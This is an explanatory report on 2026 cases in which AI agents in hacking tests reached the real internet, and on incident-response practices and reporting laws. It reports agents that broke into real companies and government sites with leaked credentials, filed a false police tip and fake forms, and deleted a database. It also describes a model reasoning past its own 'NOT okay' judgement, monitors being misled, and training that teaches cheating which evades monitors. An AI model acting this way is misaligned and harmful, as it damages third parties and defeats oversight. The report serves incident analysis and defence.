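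In one challenge, the fictional company had the same name as a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it. Gemini, Google's model, also broke into a company that shared its name with a fictional target, by guessing a password. In Google's other two cases, Gemini searched the web for the name and found public repositories containing other companies' credentials, which it used to enter their systems.

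Correcting the supplier's set-up could prevent all of these breaches, so it would be misleading to count them as independent evidence about four developers' models. They are more like the failures of the 100 shops whose agents share a flaw. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures.

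That is right about how the agents got out, but not about what they did afterwards. Anthropic's models behaved differently from one another on the open internet, and in later experiments Anthropic found faults in the models as well as in the connection.

A shared supplier also helps warnings spread. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew of the misconfiguration until Anthropic's review. It notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told the other developers at around the same time. One public report about Hugging Face therefore seems to have led, within about ten days, to the discovery of breaches at several companies that had not been looking for them.

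### What a report must contain

Before anyone can fix the cause of an incident, they have to find it, and public reports rarely contain enough to do so. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes. They divide the causes into three groups:

- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, learning methods, standing instructions and scaffolding.
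- **Contextual factors** come from the particular job, such as an unclear task, excessive permissions or a hostile web page.
- **Cognitive errors** are observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. Ezell and colleagues use the term without assuming that an agent has a human-like mind.

The paper applies the scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract confidential data. The email was a contextual factor, and the scaffolding's failure to filter it was a system factor. The cognitive error is harder to identify. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the email's instructions from the user's, or it may have distinguished them and followed the email's anyway. Microsoft's fix might address one fault and not the other, but the public advisories do not include the logs that would show which fault occurred.

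For this reason, Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to include the exact version of the model and system, the run's settings, and the software tools the agent could use and what they allowed it to do. Reports should also include the relevant parts of the activity log, with private details removed. Developers should keep the complete log, with timestamps and the model's written reasoning, and a record of recent changes to the system. After a severe incident, investigators may also need access to the same model to rerun it.

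A user's prompt helps identify contextual factors, and scaffolding logs help identify system factors. The model's reasoning and actions help identify factors in all three groups, so a report that omits them can seldom explain why the agent acted as it did. The model's written reasoning is still imperfect evidence, because it does not always match the process that produced the actions.

### Anthropic's two explanations

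In July, Anthropic also had transcripts, which showed that Claude had repeatedly described the real systems in its reasoning as part of the exercise. This evidence led Anthropic to conclude that the models had been misled, and it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in the model's own behavior.

In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude said. By then it had rerun the models from points within the original transcripts, changing the evidence to see whether they acted differently.

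The most worrying result concerned Claude Mythos 5, which had published the malicious package. The package ran on 15 real systems, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that the setting was simulated, partly because the date was 2026. That belief does not seem to explain the attack, because stronger signs that the setting was real hardly changed the model's behaviour, though they made it more likely to mention possible harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

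In July Anthropic had stressed that its newest model, an internal one, stopped attacking once it recognised that its target was real. In most reruns of that episode, however, the model continued the attack, so the original outcome may have been lucky. Claude Opus 4.7 had also recognised that its target was real, but assumed the target was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A clear statement of scope would therefore probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but might have done less to restrain Mythos 5.

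In Ezell's terms, Anthropic has done well at identifying the contextual factors, which were the open connection and a prompt that set no limits on where to look. It describes the cognitive errors as biased reasoning and recklessness. It examined its training for the system factors behind the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can dispute its interpretation, and agreed to an independent investigation by METR. The initial agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and runs for eight weeks, whereas METR and Redwood had only six days at OpenAI.

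Anthropic used the same evidence to test its defences. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably. But Anthropic tested them on incidents it already knew about, so they may do worse on unfamiliar ones.

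The other reports explain much less. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Gemini believed the companies' websites were part of its test. Anthropic had withdrawn much the same claim about its own models little more than a week earlier, after experiments. Google does not appear to have described any similar experiments. Without a transcript, nobody outside Google or Irregular can judge whether Gemini misread its situation or had good reason to know that the websites were real.

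The account of the false police tip is more useful because it identifies a gap in Claude's instructions that Anthropic could correct at once. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms. This gap does not explain why the model invented a witness's recollection. None of the rules mentions doing that, but most people would know not to.

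PocketOS's chief executive also gives a contextual cause, claiming that the agent could bypass its guardrails because it had blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation. That is plausible, and narrower permissions would be sensible whatever else went wrong. But as a customer who lost a database, he has reason to stress the product's weaknesses over his own choices. The agent's log would help settle how much each contributed.

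### Six runs in 141,006

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found six runs in which Claude broke into real systems. Four of these attacked the same company, so the review counted three incidents in total.

If *p* is the chance that a run ends in a break-in, the chance of at least one in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 6 in 141,006, another 100,000 runs would produce 4.3 such runs on average, with a 99% chance of at least one. Counting the three incidents instead of the six runs gives an average of about two and an 88% chance. Three incidents allow only a rough estimate of the rate. The usual 95% interval is 0.4 to 6.2 incidents per 100,000 runs, which puts the chance of at least one anywhere from about 36% to over 99%.

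These figures rest on three assumptions that don't hold well: that the runs were independent, that Anthropic detected every break-in, and that future runs will resemble past ones. The four runs against one company shared an unlucky name, so they were likely to go wrong together. Anthropic later found another incident in transcripts that its search had missed. Anthropic also now knows about the open connection, so the next 100,000 runs should be safer unless a different fault arises.

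The rate depends even more on which runs are counted. Anthropic did not say in its July account how many of the 141,006 runs had a live connection. If only 1,400 did, the rate among those would be one in 233. After finding the January case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed, and the company found no further cases as severe. The total was now seven runs with break-ins, or one in 69 million transcripts, compared with one in 23,500 runs in July. In AISI's July test, where every run had internet access, agents took unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12.

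The rate is uncertain, but the calculation shows that a failure too rare to appear in a few thousand test runs can become likely when a company launches hundreds of thousands of agents.

### What self-reporting leaves out

Nearly all these cases are public because a developer reported them or a journalist forced their disclosure. The developers that search most thoroughly will find the most incidents, so ranking developers by the number they disclose would penalize thorough searching. Anthropic's record, for example, looks worse than Google's partly because Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and described what it found in detail.

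Developers also decide how serious an incident sounds. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by its agents, some on federal, state and local government websites. The agents had exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms they should not have and bypassed restrictions on access to public data. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact", while the White House's new Super Intelligence Force spoke of "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that the agents submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department form, but that all were incomplete and the department processed none. Both descriptions could fit that case.

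Affected parties may also prefer silence. Anthropic left the outside organisations' names out of its October report at the request of some of them. A company may not want its customers to know that an agent got in with a guessed password. Such silence protects the victim but keeps others with the same weakness from learning about it.

Outsiders can partly check what companies disclose. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that the research laboratory Transluce recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on the US Education Department's website by agents presumably connected with OpenAI. OpenAI had reported unintended contact with other agencies' sites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. According to The Next Web, researchers claim that OpenAI's agents used at least ten sites that the company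 had not disclosed. These findings suggest that OpenAI's published list is incomplete, though outsiders often have to infer whose agent they have seen.

Estimates of how many incidents are missing vary accordingly. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, but its author, who sells security products, puts the number of laboratory reports and other documented instances at "most likely over 80". The gap may partly reflect what he counts as a single incident. He estimates that about half the incidents reached an outside party.

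His count covers training and testing, where a few developers hold extensive transcripts. Businesses that use agents have fewer records and no obvious reason to publish their failures. Lemkin's case became known because he was an angry customer with a large audience. The seed shop's owner would probably restore her orders, apologise to seven customers and say nothing more. The small number of published failures is therefore poor evidence that deployed agents rarely fail, and the published cases probably overrepresent dramatic losses.

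Public databases inherit these gaps, and counting their entries can introduce further errors. The OECD's incident monitor, which gathers cases from news articles, has two entries for the same three breaches, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) and *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), so anyone who counts entries will count the breaches twice. The AI Incident Database (2026) created an entry on 30 July for an event that Anthropic had disclosed on 7 April, in which a model posted details of its escape from a sandbox on public websites. A count by date of entry would place that event nearly four months after its disclosure, in the same week as Anthropic's three breaches.

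## The response procedure of NIST, the NSA and CISA

A developer whose transcripts show a break-in must decide which agents to stop, what to save and whom to call. On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices meant to settle most of these decisions in advance. The practices cover control incidents, in which an agent significantly oversteps its limits without anyone directing it to. The Vanguard USA quotes CISA as saying that the agencies were thinking particularly of unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. Most of the agents in the summer's hacking tests fit that description.

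### Before the agents run

Practice 1 covers technical controls. Some are standard in computer security, such as least privilege and a strict list of permitted network addresses. Others address what agents might do to one another and their surroundings. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure, meaning computing environments that the operator discards after one run, so that an agent cannot leave a note or a stolen password for the next. Agents should communicate only through intended channels. Operators should also watch for any way an agent could copy the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or run a model where nobody monitors it, since an agent that did either might keep running after the operator stopped the original.

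Unlike ordinary software, an agent that gets stuck may search for a gap in the firewall. The agencies therefore advise operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", so operators cannot assume that a forgotten setting will go unnoticed. The agencies also want operators to build a means of stopping agents quickly and to state the scope of each task clearly. Stating the scope takes almost no effort, and it greatly reduced attacks in AISI's simulations.

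Practice 2 is about preparing people. The organisation should assess the risks of a training run or test before it begins, and senior leaders should be satisfied with those risks. One assessment can cover several runs, according to National Law Review. The organisation also needs a way for outsiders to report an agent's behaviour, and written criteria for recognising and scoring incidents and near-misses.

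Severity is harder to score for agents because the damage so far may not reflect the danger. The agencies mention two factors, the uninstructed actions themselves and their effect on internal or external systems. Suppose an operator scores each from 0 to 3. An agent that emails 40 customers without permission might get 1 for the action and 2 for the effect, while an agent that disables its own monitor inside a sandbox might get 3 and 0. Both totals are 3, but a company that ranked incidents by damage alone would deal with the disabled monitor after the emails. Acting on the higher of the two scores would be better. Until the agencies produce a common scoring system, each organisation has to decide how to weigh these factors itself.

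Staff also need practice in applying the criteria. The agencies recommend drills that cover everything from detection to reporting. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, runs exercises in which participants talk through an AI failure. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in a program for detecting deepfakes after it has assessed a video with grave geopolitical consequences. This tests judgement well, but an exercise for agents should also test the stop button and include an ambiguous alert, because people who run hacking tests see hacking every day and can easily dismiss such an alert. SANS, a security training organisation, asks whether a company has rehearsed for a week with two or more serious incidents.

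Saul (2026), who manages incident response for customers of Amazon's cloud business, recommends drawing up a decision tree for containment before an incident. It should show what the organisation can isolate without breaking its live systems, and the consequences of doing nothing. He also recommends listing in advance every account, key and token that software uses, so that responders don't have to search for an agent's credentials while the agent is using them.

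Practice 2 also calls for independent outside auditors. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few little-known research groups, such as METR and Redwood, instead of established security firms. A serious incident may need both kinds of auditor, because a security firm is better at tracing a stolen password through a network, while METR's staff are better at working out from thousands of transcripts why the agents took it.

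### Watching the agents and the monitors

Under practice 3, operators define what each agent may do and where, then monitor for anything outside those bounds. They should watch the model, the harness, the host computer and the network, because a single layer can mislead. For example, if the seed shop's agent treats all 38 pairs of orders as duplicates, its written reasoning will describe a successful clean-up, but the database's records will include payments that should raise doubts. The agencies also suggest canaries, such as a fake password that no legitimate task requires. Any use of the password probably means that an agent has gone somewhere it should not be.

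Practice 4 concerns the monitors. A monitor built on a language model reads the agent's output, which may contain text designed to mislead it, such as a false claim that a supervisor has already approved the run. The agencies therefore recommend keeping agents away from the monitoring software and its logs, and having both people and AI systems attack the monitors to find their weaknesses. They recommend using AI systems for such attacks on controls only where a stray action could not harm critical systems.

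### Saving the model and its reasoning

After an ordinary intrusion, investigators copy disks and logs, and can usually get another copy of the same version of the affected software. A model in training is harder to recover because it keeps changing, and developers may overwrite its checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) to free storage. Practice 5 is therefore to preserve the weights, intermediate checkpoints and the agent's environment, as far as the investigation needs them. With the right checkpoint, investigators can rerun the model and change one piece of evidence at a time. Anthropic did this with its own models and had to withdraw its first explanation of their behaviour.

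A saved checkpoint is also a working copy of a model that has misbehaved, so the developer must store it where no agent can start it. Most businesses don't have this problem because they use models on somebody else's servers and can't save the weights. The seed shop's owner can record which version her agent used, but she depends on the developer to keep that version. She would need to have a contract requiring this in place before anything goes wrong.

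Reasoning records are easier to save if someone has arranged to keep them. The agencies want tamper-resistant, timestamped logs that are complete enough to reconstruct each agent's actions, calls to software tools and written reasoning. The logs should include refused actions, since these may be the only trace of a near-miss. People should then verify the key facts, and a model from a different family should cross-check them. METR and Redwood lacked that cross-check at OpenAI, where one of the models under investigation read most of the transcripts.

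*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends preserving evidence before anyone's preferred explanation becomes the official account. Responders would secure the logs, restrict access to them and record which versions of the model and test were running. It is sensible to do this first because temporary logs are often lost within a week, and the explanation can be worked out later.

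Keeping everything also creates privacy problems. The seed shop's full log contains its customers' names, purchases and delivery notes. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile their evidence rules with their privacy duties and deletion schedules before an incident. It also notes that the practices don't cover legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court, and suggests having a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate. That may protect the company, but it could also reduce what the company is willing to share with the people its agent harmed.

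### Which agents to stop

Under Practice 6, operators should shut down the affected runs automatically and pause similar agents. They should then revoke the credentials that the agents reached, rebuild compromised environments and remove anything that could restore the agents' access, such as a hidden communication channel. Speed matters because agents can keep collecting secrets until they are shut down. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read nearly three passwords, keys or other secrets a minute between the first alert and the first shutdowns.

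The agencies also want shutdown policies for control failures and for monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering. One reason to shut an agent down when its monitor fails is that the agent may have caused the failure. Under this rule, an unreliable monitor will repeatedly interrupt legitimate work, so an operator who adopts it also has to invest in better monitors.

Deciding which agents are "similar" is difficult when nobody knows the cause of the incident. If the fault is in the model, every agent built on it is suspect. If the cause is an impossible task, other agents working on that task are at risk, and if it is a stolen credential, any system that accepts the credential is affected. An operator could pause all these agents at first, then release each group as investigators rule out the cause that connects it to the incident.

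How many agents to pause also depends on what they do. Pausing a research test for a day delays the research by a day, but pausing a hospital's agents might leave patients without appointments. Many customers can't choose, because some business platforms can only stop every agent at once.

### Checking the repair before a restart

Restarting agents requires more care than stopping them. Practice 7 calls for rebuilding from versions of the model, harness and software tools that the organisation has verified, and fixing or reporting any flaw the agent exploited. Before the restart, staff should check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. Someone must also record the decision to restart and the remaining risk. Johnson reports that the agencies want executives more involved in decisions about pausing and restarting. However, an operator that waited for an executive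 before every stop would lose the benefit of automatic shutdown.

The agencies recommend verifying that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. A replay is useful because it tests the monitor on exactly the same commands, but it doesn't show what the agent will try once its original approach is blocked. To find that out, testers have to let an agent work on a comparable task in a safe environment. *Eurasia Review*'s "The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker" similarly argues that a clean restart doesn't prove the organisation has fixed the fault, and that the revised controls should survive a comparable challenge.

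One clean trial is weak evidence that a repair worked, because agents behave differently from run to run. If a fault appears in 5% of runs and the repair did nothing, 20 trials in a row will still be clean about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Testers would need 59 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

### Recovery that does not train the fault in deeper

If an incident happens during training, the developer also has to consider what the model learned from it. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If agents earned rewards by using a forbidden channel, closing the channel does not remove the tendency the model learned. The October practices call for "training-safe recovery", which means recovering without reinforcing the behaviour behind the incident or making future misbehaviour harder to detect.

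Punishing misbehaviour can make it harder to detect. Suppose agents cheat in 100 training runs, and the developer penalises the 60 that a monitor catches. The other 40 still earn a full reward, so training favours whatever kept them from being noticed. The model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses, perhaps by writing less of its plan into its reasoning. The monitor would then report fewer incidents, and the developer might conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

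A safer recovery would return to a checkpoint from before the cheating began and correct the exercise that rewarded it. The developer could also keep one monitor out of training, so that the model is never rewarded or penalised based on that monitor's findings. Going back to an old checkpoint may waste weeks of expensive computing, and investigators first have to find out when the cheating started, which is another reason to keep intermediate checkpoints. Ordinary security has no close equivalent to this problem, because restoring a server from a backup involves no training.

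### Telling those affected, the government and the public

Practice 8 is to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if the agent only used those systems to reach its final target. In the Hugging Face case, this would include the customer whose rented computing environment the agents took over. Such victims are easy to miss because investigators naturally focus on the main one.

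An agent's victims could learn more about what happened than a human intruder's victims, because the agent's operator may have a record of each command and the reasoning that preceded it. The agencies recommend sharing timelines and transcripts with the affected party's responders. These may contain other victims' passwords or describe unfixed flaws, so the operator will need time to edit them. The first message can be much shorter. It should give the times, the addresses and accounts the agent used, any credentials it took, and the name of somebody to call, but it doesn't have to explain why the agent did it.

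Operators should also share what they learn with the companies that supply their models, tests and computing. The summer's breaches showed the value of this, since one supplier's faulty set-up affected four developers.

Under Practice 9, organisations would first make any reports the law requires, then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to NIST's AI centre and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, because a list of compromised systems would leave out what is new about the incident.

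Practice 10 calls for telling the public "where appropriate" and as early as feasible. Each company must decide what is appropriate, and Google's decision not to announce its three breaches shows how differently companies may decide. Public reports would also be more useful in a common format. The *Eurasia Review* article proposes a short record of the agent's assignment, the limit it crossed, how staff detected and contained the incident, the effects on outsiders and the conditions for restarting. The record would separate observations from theories about the agent's intent.

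### Four signals, with hindsight

The table pairs each of four warnings from the Hugging Face timeline with the practice that, in hindsight, would most likely have helped. The agencies wrote the practices after the incident, with the summer's events in mind, so a good match is not an independent test of the practices.

| Signal in 2026 | Practice | What it would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May: an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet | 2. Response readiness | Written criteria under which either discovery counts as an incident |
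| 27 June: responders traced suspicious scanning to the test and found the message board | 6. Shutdown | Stopping the agents involved and pausing similar ones |
| 5 July: responders found an unauthorised administrator account | 7. Containment check | Showing that agents could not get out again before testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July: a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | 1. Technical controls | A ready means of stopping the whole test within minutes |

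The case for practice 6 is strongest on 27 June, because the responders lacked only a rule requiring them to stop. The case is less clear for the July restart. OpenAI had blocked the flaw that the agents used, so a simple replay of the incident would probably have failed there and looked reassuring. The agents then found another way out. Only a new escape attempt, by people or agents in a safe environment, had much chance of revealing that second route.

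The table also omits alerts that turned out to be harmless. Rules strict enough to stop the test on 27 June would have stopped other tests too. Without knowing how many, nobody can tell how much work the practices would have interrupted for each real incident they caught.

### The workshop report and the planned revision

On 2 November, NIST published Internal Report 8621, which summarizes its May workshop on incident management. NIST's notice, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), puts attendance at more than 400. The workshop took place two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, so the participants' warnings were not a reaction to it. The report records informed opinion, and nobody at the workshop tested one response procedure against another.

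Participants warned that isolating one computer may not contain a compromised agent, because the agent can act through every service it has access to. ExecutiveGov reports that they wanted more attention to "authorization-scoped containment", which means revoking an agent's permissions, wherever it is running. If the seed shop's owner switches off the laptop on which she started her agent, the agent may still be running on a cloud server and deleting orders. Revoking its database credential stops the deletions whether it is running on the laptop or the server.

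Participants also wanted records from the "reasoning layer", where a prompt injection or a change in the model's behaviour may be visible before it affects the network. They asked for common evidence formats, and for contracts that specify which supplier must report an incident. According to MeriTalk, they recognised that preserving prompts and outputs conflicts with protecting the sensitive information in them. The workshop did not resolve that conflict, and companies will probably have to settle it case by case until NIST offers guidance.

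NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response, for AI. The report warns that conventional procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. Anthropic objected to the guide's definition of an incident, and Technology Policy Institute (2026) found the same objection from Microsoft in a review of responses to NIST's January request.

NIST may split the guide into one part on attacks and another on misuse and malfunction. This would help specialists, but both parts should begin with the same steps, because responders often cannot tell at first which kind of incident they face. NIST may also update SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs, and plans a standing community of practitioners to share lessons and hold exercises. It has set no deadlines for this work, so operators will have to rely on the October practices and the existing guide for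 some time.

### Japanese and industry alternatives

Japan AISI, a government institute separate from the British one, bases its incident-response approach, AI-IRS, on the premise that "incidents are inevitable". It assesses AI systems on their observability (whether people can see what a system is doing) and controllability (whether they can contain it). Like NIST, the institute thinks SP 800-61 does not deal adequately with AI. It is particularly worried about excessive shutdowns, which can happen when an organisation suspends everything because it cannot tell how far an incident has spread.

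The American agencies put more emphasis than Japan AISI on stopping quickly and pausing similar agents, partly because they wrote mainly for developers, who can postpone a test. Japan AISI wrote for organisations that deploy and operate AI, where a shutdown may deprive customers of a service. The two approaches are compatible if the operator's records are good enough to let it stop the dangerous agents without stopping the rest. Otherwise, it has to choose between stopping too many agents and stopping too few. Japan AISI's document is also less of a checklist, since it explains what is needed and why instead of listing best practices.

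The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has an AI incident-response framework that gives defenders playbooks for attacks such as prompt injection. The October definition of control incidents excludes incidents whose primary cause is such an attack. A business that uses agents would want a playbook of this kind in case a rival hides instructions in a delivery note. The framework would help less with an agent that nobody has attacked, which is where the October practices are strongest.

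### Who the practices leave out

The practices are voluntary. Two days before they appeared, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the Trump administration to make federal safety standards and independent testing mandatory (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). A developer competing with rivals has an obvious reason to skip a voluntary pause. But severity scores and training-safe recovery are new, and a law that specified their details now might require methods that turn out not to work. Lawmakers could more safely require a company to have a plan and follow it.

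Contracts may give the practices some force in the meantime. National Law Review expects the new definitions to affect insurance questionnaires and lawsuits as well as contracts. Mayer Brown's *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026) explains that, when an agent causes harm without an attacker, the parties may disagree over whether the event was a security incident, a product defect or an inherent limit of the technology. A customer who wants notice of such events would be wise to mention them in the contract, though this would not help outsiders who never signed it.

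The TechRadar author who objected that the agencies wrote for the laboratories is also concerned about outsiders. The agencies say their practices may also apply to those who deploy agents, and NSA (2026) "strongly" encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt them. Deployers can also use the guidance on agents that American and allied agencies issued in the spring. Edwards (2026), in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*, reports that it recommends introducing agents gradually and making clear who is accountable for them.

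An organisation that finds somebody else's agent in its systems gets less guidance. It can treat the event as an ordinary intrusion and follow NIST's general guide for much of the response, but it also needs to know how to find the agent's operator and what to ask for. SANS suggests that a company's response plan should cover a breach caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its customers. The TechRadar article also recommends that companies publish a contact that developers can find and keep access logs long enough for a late warning to be useful.

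His complaint about identity is partly right. As he points out, the four monitoring layers in practice 3 omit the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. The agencies do address credentials in their advice on least privilege and revocation, and ExecutiveGov reports that they refer to separate federal guidance on protecting identity tokens. Still, an operator could monitor all four layers without noticing that an agent had created a new login. Revocation is also limited, because the agencies tell an organisation to revoke only the credentials "under the organization's control". If an agent has obtained a token for somebody else's system, that system's owner must cancel it, and can do so only after someone tells them.

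Cost may also limit who follows the practices. The *Eurasia Review* article warns that independent evaluations and protected logs could be too expensive for small research teams, and proposes common templates and shared testing facilities. The seed shop needs far less than a laboratory, because its owner has no model weights to store or training to repair. She could cover most of what applies to her with a restricted account, a backup, a saved log and a list of phone numbers.

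There is little evidence that organisations have adopted the practices. The NSA's announcement names no adopter. OpenAI had planned severity levels, faster alerts and named decision-makers in August, and by 1 October AISI had described stronger network isolation and real-time monitoring. Both acted before the practices existed, and members of an industry consortium commented on the drafts, so the agencies may so far have learned more from developers than developers have from them. Adoption would be clearer if a company published its severity criteria and drill results, or showed that it had delayed a restart because a containment check failed.

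## Reporting duties and government channels

The October practices let an operator decide whether to tell the government about a control incident, but the European Union and California already require developers to report certain AI incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. Legislators drafted these requirements before the Hugging Face intrusion, mostly with deaths and large-scale destruction in mind, so an agent that quietly enters someone else's server can fall outside them.

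Incident reporting is distinct from information sharing and incident response, though people often confuse them. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) contains slides that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, presented at the agency's May workshop. The Forum defines information sharing as a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It defines incident reporting as formally notifying a designated authority, within a set time, that a qualifying incident has happened, and incident response as containing an incident and recovering from it.

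Sharing information, responding to an incident and filing a legally required report are separate tasks. Irregular shared information in July when it told several developers that its tests had an open internet connection, and Anthropic was responding when it stopped all its hacking tests. Neither step would satisfy a law that requires a report, and filing a report does not stop an agent. The Forum warned against assuming that reporting mandates can substitute for the ability to respond.

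### Who must report, and when

The table gives the main duties as they stood in late 2026.

| Rules | Who reports | To whom | First report due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | National authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Applies, but the rules on which systems are high-risk start in December 2027 |
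| EU AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | The model's provider | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Applies |
| EU code of practice for those models | Companies that signed | As above | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary to sign |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent threat, to law enforcement | Applies |
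| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | From 1 January 2027 |
| US, CIRCIA | Organisations in critical infrastructure | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Final rule under review |

The EU has separate duties for AI systems and for the models inside them. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes, such as biometric identification or the administration of justice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, their providers may send an incomplete first report if needed to meet the deadline. They must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. A developer that retrained a faulty agent without first telling the authorities could therefore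 break the law.

This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but almost no one has to report under it yet because an amendment to the Act (Council of the EU, 2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment also redirected reports from companies that make both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it. These companies will usually report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act, and the Office will inform the national authority.

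For now, incidents involving agents are more likely to come under the reporting duty for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for the dangers of the most advanced models. Companies must report these incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets specific deadlines. Companies that signed it have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. They must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

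The first report covers what happened, the harm, the model's part in it and the company's response. The analysis of causes can come later, and must include the model's outputs, the inputs it received and any safeguard that failed. This is close to what Ezell and colleagues wanted from incident reports.

A Californian report contains much less. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York will require the same four items, but with a much shorter deadline. Illinois has a law on audits, which complement incident reports by examining a developer's controls.

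The rules for CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, instead put the reporting duty on the organisation that suffers an incident. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its duties depend on a final rule that CISA has not yet published. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and that it was still there on 11 November. The deadlines in the table come from the Act and the 2024 proposal, and the final rule will determine who must meet them. The rule is likely to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

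### One event under each set of rules

Suppose that in February 2027 a developer is testing how well an unreleased agent can hack. The agent reaches the open internet and copies 600 non-public files from a government website. Nobody is injured and the website keeps working. The developer notices two weeks later.

| Rules | Is it reportable? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | No | The agent is not on the market |
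| EU, general-purpose models | Unclear | Whether copying the files did one of the harms in the Act |
| EU code of practice | Probably | Whether the breach was "serious" |
| California and New York | No | Nobody was hurt and no catastrophe was in prospect |
| CISA | Perhaps, by the website's owner | Who the owner is, and whether it notices |

The EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models can apply to the event even though it happened during a test. *Recital 115* of the AI Act refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use" of a model, and the code of practice counts versions with their safeguards removed as versions of the same model. The rules are less clear about experimental models that the developer never means to release, such as the one responsible for most of the attack on Hugging Face.

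It is harder to decide whether the event is a serious incident. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which requires a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Copying a file does not in itself meet any of these criteria. If the 600 files were about people claiming disability benefits in an EU country, the developer might have infringed those people's right to data protection. If the files were drafts of a road-building plan, it would be hard to show that copying them met any of the criteria.

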